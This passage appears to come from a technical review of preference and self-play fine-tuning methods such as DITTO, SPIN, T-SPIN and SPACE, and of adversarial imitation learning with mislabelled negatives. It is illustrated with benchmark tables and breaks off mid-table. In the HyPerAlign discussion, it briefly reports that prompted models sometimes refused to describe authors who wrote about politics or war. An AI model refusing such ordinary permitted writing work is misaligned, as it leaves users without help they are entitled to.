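In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of why DITTO might beat imitation. They set up tasks in which they knew the true reward. In one, shorter responses were better, and the reference model rarely wrote short ones. DPO, which makes the worse response less likely, shortened the responses far more than supervised training on the preferred ones did. In another task, the best length was the average length in the dataset, which the model already tended to produce, and the two methods did about equally well. On-policy sampling also helped more when good responses were rare, and in that case DPO with on-policy samples did best.

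By this account, a personal style is a promising case for DITTO, because an instruction-tuned model seldom writes like any particular person. DPO also won clearly on a third task, which resembles this case even more closely. Tajwar and colleagues cut most responses in the preference data short so that the data looked unlike the model's own output, as a stranger's demonstrations would.

They explain the advantage by the direction in which each method measures the distance to the target. Let $p$ be the model's current distribution and $q$ the target. Apart from a normalising constant, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the log probability of a response $y$ by

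$$\eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \eta\, p(y)\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

The first expression belongs to supervised learning, and the second to the reverse KL divergence, which on-policy reinforcement learning minimises. Suppose two good answers should each have probability 0.45, and the model gives them 0.10 and 0.02. Supervised learning pushes them up by 0.35 and 0.43, so the rarer answer gets the larger push. The reverse divergence pushes them up by 0.32 and 0.10. Minimising it therefore concentrates probability on the good answer that the model already writes more often, and does so faster than supervised learning. For someone who wants one recognisable style, that is a reasonable trade. Tajwar and colleagues don't prove that DPO minimises this divergence, only that pushing down suitable negatives separates good from bad responses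 faster.

Their results on likelihood displacement are also mildly encouraging for DITTO. In a small simulated task, the preferred responses gained probability when there were few prompts and lost it when there were many. In full-scale runs, the preferred responses lost probability with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one dataset and gained it with Mistral 7B on another, whose paired responses differed more in meaning. Those two runs differed in model, data and starting point, so the cause is uncertain. Razin and colleagues also produced displacement even with a single prompt. Still, displacement seems less likely when the demonstrations are few and very unlike the model's output.

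The timing of the contrast may matter too. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) split the DPO gradient during an on-policy run into an upward part, which raises the probability of preferred outputs, and a downward part, which lowers the probability of rejected ones. At first the upward part pointed towards the finished model and the downward part pointed away from it. By step 120 the downward part had begun to point towards the finished model, and by step 150 the upward part pointed away from it. If this holds generally, it makes sense to start with supervised training and then add the contrast, as DITTO does.

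In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, however, a reward function or reward model was used to pick the better response, so the experiments show the value of lowering the probability of responses that really are worse.

### Is personal style a special case?

Much of the objection to labelling all of the model's outputs as negative no longer applies if the goal is text that a given person would write, because a generic email is then a worse answer however polished it is. Li and colleagues at Bilibili found that preference learning helped most on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't list its properties, and matching a person's style is surely one of those tasks. Participants in the DITTO study got worse results from prompts they wrote themselves than from examples.

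Measurements support the premise for untrained models. Shaikh and colleagues' judge preferred the author's own text to GPT-4's unaided attempt 98.8% of the time. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a newer judge and several methods in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*. The table shows how often the judge rated each model's text as closer to the author's style than the author's own text.

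| Model | Students' texts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, task alone | 2.5% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B after DITTO | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 21% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet with examples | 43.5% | 53.5% |

If these figures are read as rates of false negatives, nearly every label is right when a model writes in its default style, and up to a quarter are wrong by the time DITTO finishes. A developer who started from Claude 3 Sonnet with examples in its prompt would be labelling almost at random. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models are probably better mimics. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen the news articles in training, which would inflate its score and overstate the error rate. But they also picked the writers whom the judge could identify most reliably, which would understate the error rate for less distinctive writers, who would be easier to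 imitate.

Their own method, TICL, doesn't change the model's weights. It adds failed attempts to the prompt, with explanations of what is wrong with them, after a check removes any that are as good as the author's text. With GPT-4o, it beat DITTO in 53% of comparisons on students' texts and 82.5% on news, though DITTO used a far smaller model. Without explanations, the failed attempts added only 2.5 points on students' texts for either large model, and the explanations added about three times as much. TICL worked poorly with Mistral 7B, so DITTO may be useful mainly for small models that can't make use of a long prompt.

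Gârbacea and Tan (2025), in *HyPerAlign*, make a fairer comparison. They gave Mistral 7B a written list of the author's traits, and its texts beat DITTO's in about 67% of comparisons on both datasets. But a 70-billion-parameter model had inferred the traits, and the judge used the same list as its criteria, which they acknowledge is a source of bias. DITTO did better for some authors who wrote about politics or war, because the prompted models sometimes refused to describe such authors or express their opinions.

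Other developers keep the contrast but choose the negatives more carefully. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) samples several responses from the generic model and uses only the one least like the user as the negative. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) makes the negatives worse by removing a character's typical vocabulary from the prompt before sampling. Both methods should reduce false negatives. Jin and colleagues object that the least likely response is often so easy to tell apart that the model learns little from it.

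Style is also only part of what people want from a text. One of DITTO's sample news articles, about two failing Japanese banks in 1997, quotes Ryutaro Hashimoto as finance minister, when he was prime minister. A judge who looks only for the author's voice has no reason to mark that down. The training label isn't based on accuracy as such either, because a model output that gave Hashimoto's correct title in the wrong style would still have been used as a negative.

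## Does training settle or degrade over repeated rounds?

If training on all-negative labels converges to the demonstrator's distribution, each round of self-play should change the model less than the round before, and extra rounds should do no harm. The original SPIN experiments roughly matched this prediction. Later teams that reran SPIN saw the model improve for about three rounds and then get slightly worse.

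### The original runs

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral 7B already given supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k. This dataset contains 200,000 conversations generated with OpenAI's chat models. They used 50,000 prompts and answers from it as demonstrations and ran four rounds of training. Their main measure was the average score on the six tests of Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard.

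SPIN's leaderboard average rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and finally 63.16, with the gain per round shrinking from 2.66 points to 0.19. By comparison, another pass of supervised fine-tuning on the starting model lowered the average to 57.23, and DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 raised it to 61.31. On MT-Bench, a set of graded conversations, SPIN's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds. Nearly four fifths of the leaderboard gain came from two tests, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The model's score fell by about a point on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

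Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But the gains would have shrunk anyway, because the learning rate was lower in the last two rounds and $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 5.0 in the fourth. At $\lambda = 5$, a pair's weight falls below 1% once the log probabilities of its two responses have moved apart by 0.9, compared with 46 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The gain of 0.19 in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the model was close to the demonstrator.

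### The reruns

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports a five-round rerun of SPIN with the same starting model and the same number of demonstrations. The rerun used ten tests, including IFEval and GPQA. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's scores.

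| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 2.76 | 8.12 | 7.95 | 14.46 | 22.25 | 22.88 |
| GSM8K | 25.85 | 30.06 | 32.47 | 36.62 | 33.32 | 35.54 |
| MMLU | 56.90 | 56.25 | 56.86 | 57.74 | 55.88 | 53.59 |
| GPQA | 28.91 | 29.53 | 29.06 | 28.39 | 27.61 | 26.21 |
| Average of all ten | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Average without IFEval and GSM8K | 44.62 | 45.32 | 44.74 | 45.04 | 44.21 | 43.47 |

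The overall average fell by only half a point after its peak, but it combines larger changes in opposite directions. Between the first round and the last, the model became much better at following explicit instructions, while its average score on the other eight tests, leaving out GSM8K, fell by almost two points and ended below the starting model's. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 50,000 demonstrations scored 40.65 overall, about the same as five rounds of SPIN.

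The GPQA result deserves little weight, because guessing among four options gives 25% and the fall is only about 15 questions. MMLU has some 14,000 questions, so its fall is too large to come from the choice of questions. It could still be an accident of one training run, and a second rerun suggests that it partly is. Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first one, also ran SPIN on Zephyr for comparison with SPACE. The two papers list identical scores after the third round on all eight tests they share, so they probably evaluated the same model. After the fifth round their scores differ widely, at 22.88 and 11.75 on IFEval and 53.59 and 56.37 on MMLU.

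The big gain in instruction following appeared in only one of the two runs, as did most of the loss on MMLU. Both runs peaked in the third round. The second run's average, over a slightly different set of tests, fell from 48.25 to 47.26 in the last two rounds. Neither paper reports repeat runs with different random seeds, or gives the $\lambda$ and learning rate used for SPIN. If both runs used Chen and colleagues' early settings throughout, they lacked the changes that may have kept the original model steady.

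Differences in set-up also affect the baselines. In the original experiments, one more pass of supervised fine-tuning left the GSM8K score at 25.85, slightly below its starting value. In the first rerun, fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the score from 25.85 to 42.25.

The demonstrations are ordinary chat, which none of these tests cover. A model could become steadily more like the demonstrator on chat prompts while getting worse at exam questions. Measuring the probability the model assigns to demonstrations held back from training would check this directly, but neither rerun reports it.

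### A comparison with the first model, and separate scoring

The two teams propose different repairs. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* introduces T-SPIN, which adds a response $y_0$ from the model as it stood before the first round. The loss ranks the demonstration $y$ above the current sample $y'$, and $y'$ above $y_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y')\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y') - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\big].$$

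Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss as before, and every probability is conditional on the prompt. The second comparison is meant to stay informative even when $y$ and $y'$ have become hard to tell apart. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.1, except that $\beta$ was zero in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ came from the same model. The loss has no reference model, so it depends on how probable a response is, not on how much its probability has changed.

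SPACE, which scores each response separately, keeps the previous round's model $\pi_t$ as a reference and gives a response the probability

$$P(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y) + \mu\,\pi_t(y)}$$

of being a demonstration, where $\mu$ is the number of samples per demonstration. Training minimises $-\log P$ on demonstrations plus $-\log(1-P)$ on samples. Under SPIN a demonstration can lose probability at no cost if its paired sample loses more. Under SPACE, that fall always increases the demonstration's part of the loss.

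The table shows ten-test averages. The two papers use different tests, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Paper and model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Triplets*, Zephyr | T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr | T-SPIN without $y_0$ | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| *SPACE*, Zephyr | SPIN | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
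| *SPACE*, Zephyr | SPACE | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| *SPACE*, Mistral | SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *SPACE*, Mistral | SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

T-SPIN and SPACE both improve in every round. *IRIS* (2026), which proposes another self-play method, also ranks them above SPIN on Zephyr, with scores of 43.56 for T-SPIN, 42.40 for SPACE and 41.17 for SPIN. Its own method scored 44.57.

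The second row doesn't fit the reason given for adding $y_0$. Without the comparison to the first model, T-SPIN scores lower and dips in the second round, but it doesn't decline in late rounds, and its MMLU score ends slightly higher than after the first round. The comparison evidently helps, but the steadiness in late rounds must come from something else. The remaining differences from SPIN are the missing reference model and, presumably, the larger multiplier on the log probabilities.

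The case for dropping the reference model is that, in SPIN's second round, the demonstration had a higher reward than the sample but a lower likelihood in nearly half of the training examples. In those examples, the model had moved towards the demonstration but was still more likely to write its own answer. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* treats this as a misalignment between training and generation. But a share near one half doesn't indicate failure, because if the model matched the demonstrator perfectly, the two responses would be interchangeable and the demonstration would be the less likely one in half of the pairs. The average log likelihoods are better evidence, since a perfect match would make them equal, and in SPIN's second and third rounds the average was lower for demonstrations than for samples. T-SPIN doesn't make them equal either, since it keeps demonstrations above samples throughout.

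T-SPIN's loss can move the model away from the demonstrator even when the two already match. Suppose an expert writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model does the same. Either answer in a pair is then equally likely to be the demonstration, so the loss without $y_0$ is lowest when all margins are zero. A zero margin leaves the model unchanged in SPIN, but in T-SPIN it makes A and B equally probable. With $\alpha = 1$, a round trained to the exact minimum would therefore move the model from 80–20 to 50–50, the next would move it back, and so on. The small term with $y_0$ does not in general fix this. T-SPIN still improved for five rounds, which suggests that its training, like SPIN's, stops well short of the minimum. Over so few rounds, the flaw in the loss seems to matter little for benchmark scores.

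### Whether the loss really becomes constant

Both papers attribute SPIN's instability to a vanishing gap between samples and demonstrations, which they say turns the loss into a constant. The loss is constant only for pairs in which the sample and the demonstration are the same response. Wang and colleagues make this mistake explicitly in their proof that SPACE stays at the demonstrator's distribution. They assume that the two distributions match and conclude that $y = y'$, but two responses drawn from the same distribution can differ.

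When the responses differ, the convexity argument for SPIN's resting point (an instance of Jensen's inequality) still applies. For example, if a model that correctly writes A and B half the time each moves to 60–40, the expected loss at $\lambda = 1$ on pairs with one A and one B rises from 0.693 to 0.714, so the loss penalises the move.

The penalty does depend heavily on $\lambda$. For small margins it is about $m^2/8$, and $m$ is proportional to $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty for the same move is only 0.0002. The diagnosis is therefore partly right, since with SPIN's usual setting the loss around the demonstrator is very shallow, though never flat.

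Even a truly constant loss would not push the model away, because its gradient is zero. The spreadsheet experiments come close to this case, since a formula has few possible forms. Xie found that 71.4% of the model's training samples were identical to the reference formula in the first round, and 76.1% later on. Three quarters of the pairs thus contributed nothing. Accuracy on a benchmark from outside the training domain rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed within 0.3 points of that level. Here the vanishing gap went together with a plateau. (One route from small gradients to instability remains. RMSProp, the optimiser in the original runs and both reruns, divides each gradient by its recent size, so small and noisy gradients can still produce steps of ordinary size.)

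The timing doesn't fit the diagnosis either. A vanishing gap should cause trouble late, when the model has nearly caught up with the demonstrator, but SPIN's average first dipped in the second round on Zephyr in one rerun and on Mistral in both. Mistral had not been fine-tuned on chat, and its samples were easy to distinguish from demonstrations. Asked which song a singer had dedicated to his grandfather, for example, it replied with a numbered list of four songs. Despite this clear gap, five rounds of SPIN in the first rerun moved Mistral's average from 42.51 to 42.32, while supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset reached 44.17.

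### Small λ, finite data and reused samples

Wang and colleagues also recorded the implicit rewards during SPIN's first round. The demonstrations' reward fell, and the margin grew only because the samples' reward fell faster. *IRIS* reports the same pattern. This is likelihood displacement, and it occurs in SPIN itself from the first round on. With SPACE, the demonstrations' reward rose in the first round and then stayed near zero. Displacement is a plausible cause of the losses on other tests, because the probability taken from both responses must move to other responses, though neither paper traces which ones.

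Even without displacement, a small $\lambda$ can magnify sampling error as well as make each exact round overshoot. Suppose a model already splits its answers evenly between A and B, as the expert does, and is trained on 100 pairs that each contain one A and one B. By chance, A might be the demonstration in 55 of them. The loss is then lowest at a score difference of $\log(55/45) = 0.20$. At $\lambda = 1$, reaching that minimum would move the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.55. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the change in log probabilities is ten times as large, and A would end at 0.88. Real runs stop before the minimum, so the damage should be smaller, but they still push the model in the direction of the sampling error.

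SPACE fixes its multiplier at 1, and T-SPIN uses 1 by default, so their steadiness could come from the multiplier as much as from the features their developers emphasise. T-SPIN's average after the second round changed little when $\alpha$ varied between 0.1 and 1, which is some evidence against this. But that test covers only one round, and overshoot builds up over several.

The supply of demonstrations is fixed too. In Wang and colleagues' runs, each of the 50,000 demonstrations comes up ten times in five rounds, while the theory assumes fresh ones. Drawing more samples from the model for each demonstration compensates only briefly. With one, three or seven samples per demonstration, SPACE averaged 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06 on Mistral after the first round, but 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75 after the third, so by then a shortage of negatives was evidently not limiting the model. New samples each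 round still helped, since extra passes over the first round's samples levelled off below the score that new samples gave in the second round.

In theory, the older samples that SPIN reuses from the second round on disturb the resting point, which Chen and colleagues derive for new samples only. Suppose the model in the four-answer example has just reached the expert's even split of A and B, after writing them with probabilities 0.30 and 0.40 a round earlier. Half of the samples still come from the older model, which wrote A less often than B, so A looks underrepresented. An exact round would raise A's probability from 0.50 to 0.53 at $\lambda = 1$, and to 0.76 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

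But reuse also dampens overshoot. With $d_t$ again the error in the log ratio of two answers, small errors now follow

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \frac{d_t + d_{t-1}}{2\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ they grow by a factor of about 2.2 per round, compared with 9 when all samples are new. They still shrink only if $\lambda$ is above one half, so mixing slows the instability but does not remove it.

*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* tests the mixing directly on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with a slight pull towards the base model in both conditions. With samples from the two previous models, the leaderboard average was 46.65, 47.19 and 47.60 over three rounds. With the same number of pairs, all from the latest model, it was 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. The two procedures are identical in the first round, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points, so single results are noisy.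 By the third round, the GSM8K difference was 3.1 points. Mixing seems to help, although the average stayed about the same without it.

The first rerun on Zephyr used only 50,000 new samples in each round, so it probably omitted this stabiliser as well. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) mixes samples from up to three past models and compares each sample with the model that wrote it. If $\lambda = 1$, comparing samples this way removes the disturbance described above, because every comparison then has its optimum at the demonstrator's distribution, however old the sample is. Running ordinary SPIN at $\lambda = 1$, with and without old samples, would help to separate these causes, but neither rerun includes that experiment.

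## Do mislabelled good outputs do measurable harm?

Mislabelled good answers may also have contributed to SPIN's late decline, but the reruns can't test this because nobody recorded which of the model's samples were good. In a simulation, the software records whether an agent completes its task, so researchers can remove successful attempts from the negatives, change nothing else, and see whether the agent learns better.

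### Removing successful episodes from the negatives

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ran this test in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds. The agent must follow a written instruction and sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. On the GoToLocal level, the instruction might be to go to the yellow key. On PickupLoc, the instruction can identify an object by its position, such as a box in front of the agent at the start. On PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another.

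Their baseline was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The discriminator $D$ reads an instruction $c$ and a whole episode $\tau$, meaning one attempt at the task, and estimates the probability that the episode is a demonstration. It minimises

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{agent}}}\big[-\log(1 - D(c,\tau))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim B_{\text{expert}}}\big[-\log D(c,\tau)\big],$$

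where $B_{\text{agent}}$ and $B_{\text{expert}}$ are stores of agent episodes and demonstrations. The agent receives a reward based on $D$ at the end of each episode. If it succeeds half the time, half of its new episodes enter the store as false negatives. Oracle filtering deletes these successful episodes from $B_{\text{agent}}$. The agent itself still never sees the simulator's verdict.

The team sized the datasets using behavioural cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning for agents. For each level, the full set is the smallest with which cloning succeeds more than 99% of the time, and it ranges from 125,000 to 354,000 demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the results of a remedy that needs no oracle.

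| Level | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering | GAIL with wrong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| GoToLocal | 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| GoToLocal | all | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| PickupLoc | 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| PickupLoc | all | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
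| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
| PutNextLocal | 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| PutNextLocal | all | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

Mislabelling does much more harm when there are few demonstrations. On GoToLocal, filtering adds 47 points with the smallest set of demonstrations, 13 with the middle one and 1 with the full set. The other levels follow the same pattern. This fits the equilibrium argument, in which wins and losses offset each other only if the demonstrations cover what a good agent does. With few demonstrations, the discriminator can learn to recognise them individually.

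Plain GAIL, which contrasts the agent with the expert, did worse than cloning in seven of the nine rows. With the false negatives removed, the same contrast beat cloning on every smaller dataset, often by a wide margin. So the case for using contrast when demonstrations are few seems to depend a good deal on what counts as a negative.

With an eighth of the demonstrations, filtering reached 93.1% on PutNextLocal, short of the paper's 99% criterion, although Żołna and colleagues write that it solved all levels. They also stopped unsuccessful runs after 48 hours, so some of the low scores may reflect slow learning rather than a permanent limit. The filter also uses knowledge that a developer would normally lack, since it ensures that every remaining negative is a failure. The experiment establishes that the labels on successful episodes caused the loss, but not that anyone could avoid it without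 an oracle.

### Pairing episodes with the wrong instruction

The remedy in the last column, fake conditioning, uses the fact that success depends on the instruction. An episode in which the agent walks to the yellow key is a success for "go to the yellow key" and almost certainly a failure for "go to the red ball". Żołna and colleagues therefore replace the instruction in each agent episode with a random different one, $\tilde{c}$, before using the episode as a negative:

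$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log(1 - D(\tilde{c},\tau_{\text{agent}}))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(c,\tau_{\text{expert}})\big].$$

The discriminator can no longer lower its loss by detecting the expert's habits alone. But it may use an easier cue, such as whether the instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room. To counter this, the team trained a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut off early, and averaged the two rewards. They also tried an auxiliary discriminator that compares agent episodes with expert episodes while the instruction is hidden, which brings the false negatives back. The table compares these variants on the smallest datasets.

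| Discriminators | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions only | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Wrong instructions and unfinished demonstrations | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Wrong instructions and agent against expert | 64.2 | 85.3 | 59.4 |

The last row is a useful second test because none of the three variants uses information from the simulator in training. Adding a reward based on authorship lowered performance by up to 32 points. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the false negatives caused the drop, although a discriminator that can't see the instruction may also mislead the agent in other ways. With eight times as many demonstrations, the drop was at most 0.4 points.

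The agent's episodes are still needed as negatives. When the negatives came only from demonstrations with wrong instructions and there was no second discriminator, success on PutNextLocal with the full dataset fell to 53.1%, far below plain GAIL. The agent apparently found behaviour that the discriminator had never seen and wrongly rewarded.

Fake conditioning needs several possible instructions, so for a level whose only instruction was to go to the red ball, the team trained an agent on the broader GoToLocal level instead. That agent reached 98.9% with the smallest dataset. Plain GAIL, trained on the single instruction, reached 78.5%, and oracle filtering raised this to 99.7%, so the harm from mislabelling good outputs doesn't depend on having many instructions.

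An earlier method replaces the oracle with the discriminator's own ranking. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained an agent to arrange blocks in a grid world and discarded the agent's highest-scoring states before using the rest as negatives. When they used only the lowest-scoring 25% as negatives, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time and training stayed stable. With a larger share, the agent learned faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps, so a short experiment would have favoured the larger share.

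### A discriminator that rejects new demonstrations

The BabyAI results show that false negatives harm the agent, but they don't show what happens inside the discriminator. Xu and Denil studied this directly in their robot simulations, where the discriminators worked from camera images. They used 50 demonstrations for a two-legged walker and for a robot arm that lifts a banana-shaped object, and 200 for an arm that stacks a red cube on a blue one.

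During training on the lifting task, each discriminator was tested on the demonstrations it had trained on, on other demonstrations by the same expert, and on known failures. The ordinary discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations and rejecting the failures, but it gradually came to reject the new demonstrations too. It had learned to recognise particular recordings, so an agent that did exactly what the expert did would have earned little reward. The discriminator trained with the non-negative correction for unlabelled data accepted both sets of demonstrations and rejected the failures throughout. It also accepted more of the agent's attempts as the agent improved, eventually about as many as the class prior implied. The match with the prior is weak evidence, since the loss itself favours an acceptance rate near that value.

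All methods came close to the expert on the walking task. On the lifting task, GAIL without regularisation learned nothing. Heavy image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) helped, but GAIL still did worse than the corrected version, which came close to the expert. On the stacking task, the ordinary discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version did much better but still fell short of the expert.

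The correction worked only with a suitable class prior. On the lifting task, the discriminator rejected everything when the prior was low and accepted everything when it was high. At 0.5 it classified both successes and failures correctly, and the agent did best. Xu and Denil note that the best value varies with the task and the number of demonstrations. Searching for it requires an independent measure of success, which is readily available in a simulation.

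Their last test gave irrelevant objects different shapes in the demonstrations and in the agent's world, so the background alone was enough to identify the source. The corrected versions still outperformed the ordinary ones. The random-labelling assumption can't explain this, because successful agent episodes no longer look like demonstrations. A likelier explanation is the floor in the loss, which keeps the discriminator from separating the two sources perfectly. This is encouraging for language models, because text written by experts almost always carries traces of its authorship, but the result comes from a single simulated task.

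### Wrong labels or a discriminator that is too flexible?

A false label does damage only if the discriminator is flexible enough to fit it, so one could restrict the discriminator and leave the labels alone. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents and ten control tasks, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared seven ways to regularise the discriminator, including the correction for unlabelled data. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, was the best overall. Ordinary dropout and weight decay came close, and on the four easiest tasks the agents did very well with no regulariser.

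This weakens the claim that relabelling is necessary, but it doesn't show that the labels are harmless. Regularisation helps because it stops the discriminator from doing what the labels train it to do. The mislabelling account also fits the finding that agents did best when negatives came from as large a store of past behaviour as possible, since a larger store retains more early failures. DITTO's replay of older samples may help for the same reason.

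On the two tasks with human demonstrations, the correction did better than spectral normalisation. Human operators pause, vary their speed and sometimes stop early, which gives a discriminator more quirks to learn. Two tasks is a small sample, but human demonstrations resemble human-written text more than demonstrations from a trained program do, and Xu and Denil tested only demonstrations from trained programs.

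Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, separated the effect of the labels from that of the discriminator. They took a fixed collection of robot episodes, about a quarter of them successful, and used a random sample of the successes as demonstrations, which nearly guaranteed random labelling. They trained agents on several rewards. The simplest gave every demonstrated state a 1 and every other state a 0, which is all-negative labelling without a discriminator. The table shows average returns on two of their four tasks, where an agent earns 1 for each of 400 steps at which the task is solved.

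| Reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, 1 or 0 | 58 | 208 |
| Ordinary discriminator | 173 | 232 |
| Discriminator with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The ordinary discriminator learned from the same labels as the first row, but it generalised, so it gave some credit to successes that resembled demonstrations. On the sliding task, this generalisation recovered far more than the correction did. The correction helped further on both tasks, even though the team left the class prior at 0.5, about twice the true share of successes.

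The correction also assumes that the demonstrations are good. In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) mixed demonstrations from one good policy with demonstrations from three worse ones. They found that correcting the labels on the agent's outputs gave results similar to plain GAIL and sometimes worse. They got better results by treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture. For a developer with careless annotators, bad demonstrations may be a more urgent problem than mislabelled good outputs.

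High accuracy at identifying an expert's episodes doesn't show whether mislabelling good outputs does harm, either. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) built negatives by pairing states with the wrong actions, much like fake conditioning. Their classifier picked out the target expert's episodes with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for the non-negative correction. But some of their datasets mixed two equally skilled experts, and a correct classification meant rejecting one of them. This is useful for cloning one consistent style, but it means that accuracy measures how well the classifier recognises who produced an episode rather than how good the episode is.

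### What carries over to language models

The filtering experiment shows that the wrong labels are themselves a cause of the harm. The mechanism, a flexible network learning to recognise a small set of demonstrations, isn't specific to robots and should apply most directly to methods that train a separate discriminator on text. In SPIN, false negatives initially add only noise, so the BabyAI figures are weak evidence of how much harm they would do there.

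Success in these simulations is also binary, because the agent either reaches the yellow key or does not. One polite email can be better than another, so some comparisons that look like false negatives in text carry information about quality. Removing every acceptable answer from the negatives would discard that information.

Mislabelling looks milder when language models are trained on tasks with checkable answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic by reinforcement learning and deliberately marked some correct answers as wrong. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models abandoned that format and then caught up. More natural errors did slightly more harm. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers rejected by a rule-based mathematics checker were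 correct, and Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists a final score of 51.8 with such errors and 54.5 after the errors were corrected.

These checkers still accept many good answers, however. Gupta and Joshi describe how random errors scale the learning signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-},$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts and $\rho^{-}$ the share of good outputs that it rejects. All-negative labelling accepts none of the model's outputs, good or bad, so $\rho^{+} = 0$, $\rho^{-} = 1$ and $J = 0$. The labels on the model's own samples thus contain no information about which are better, and everything the training learns about quality has to come from the demonstrations. A model whose checker rejects one format can switch to another, but under all-negative labelling the only way out is to resemble the demonstrations.

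Fake conditioning would be easy to apply to a language model by pairing its answers with other people's prompts, but the discriminator would mostly learn to judge relevance. Agents in a grid world usually fail by doing the wrong task, whereas a chat model's poor answers are normally on topic, so a discriminator trained on mismatched prompts would probably not learn to reject them. Oracle filtering transfers better. A developer could run SPIN on mathematics problems twice, once with all samples as negatives and once without those that have correct final answers.

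## Can a critic learn quality instead of authorship?

Authorship is easier to detect in text than in a grid world, where an agent that walks to the yellow key looks much like an expert doing the same. Expert and model answers usually differ in length, layout and phrasing, so a discriminator can tell them apart without assessing their quality.

The ideal score, the log density ratio, shows how this shortcut distorts the reward. Suppose an expert answers correctly 90% of the time and uses bullet points in 95% of answers, while the model answers correctly 70% of the time and uses bullet points in 10%. If correctness and format are independent, each answer's score is the sum of its log ratios for correctness and format, as shown below.

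| Answer | Score at the start | Score once the model uses bullet points in 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bullet points | 2.50 | 0.25 |
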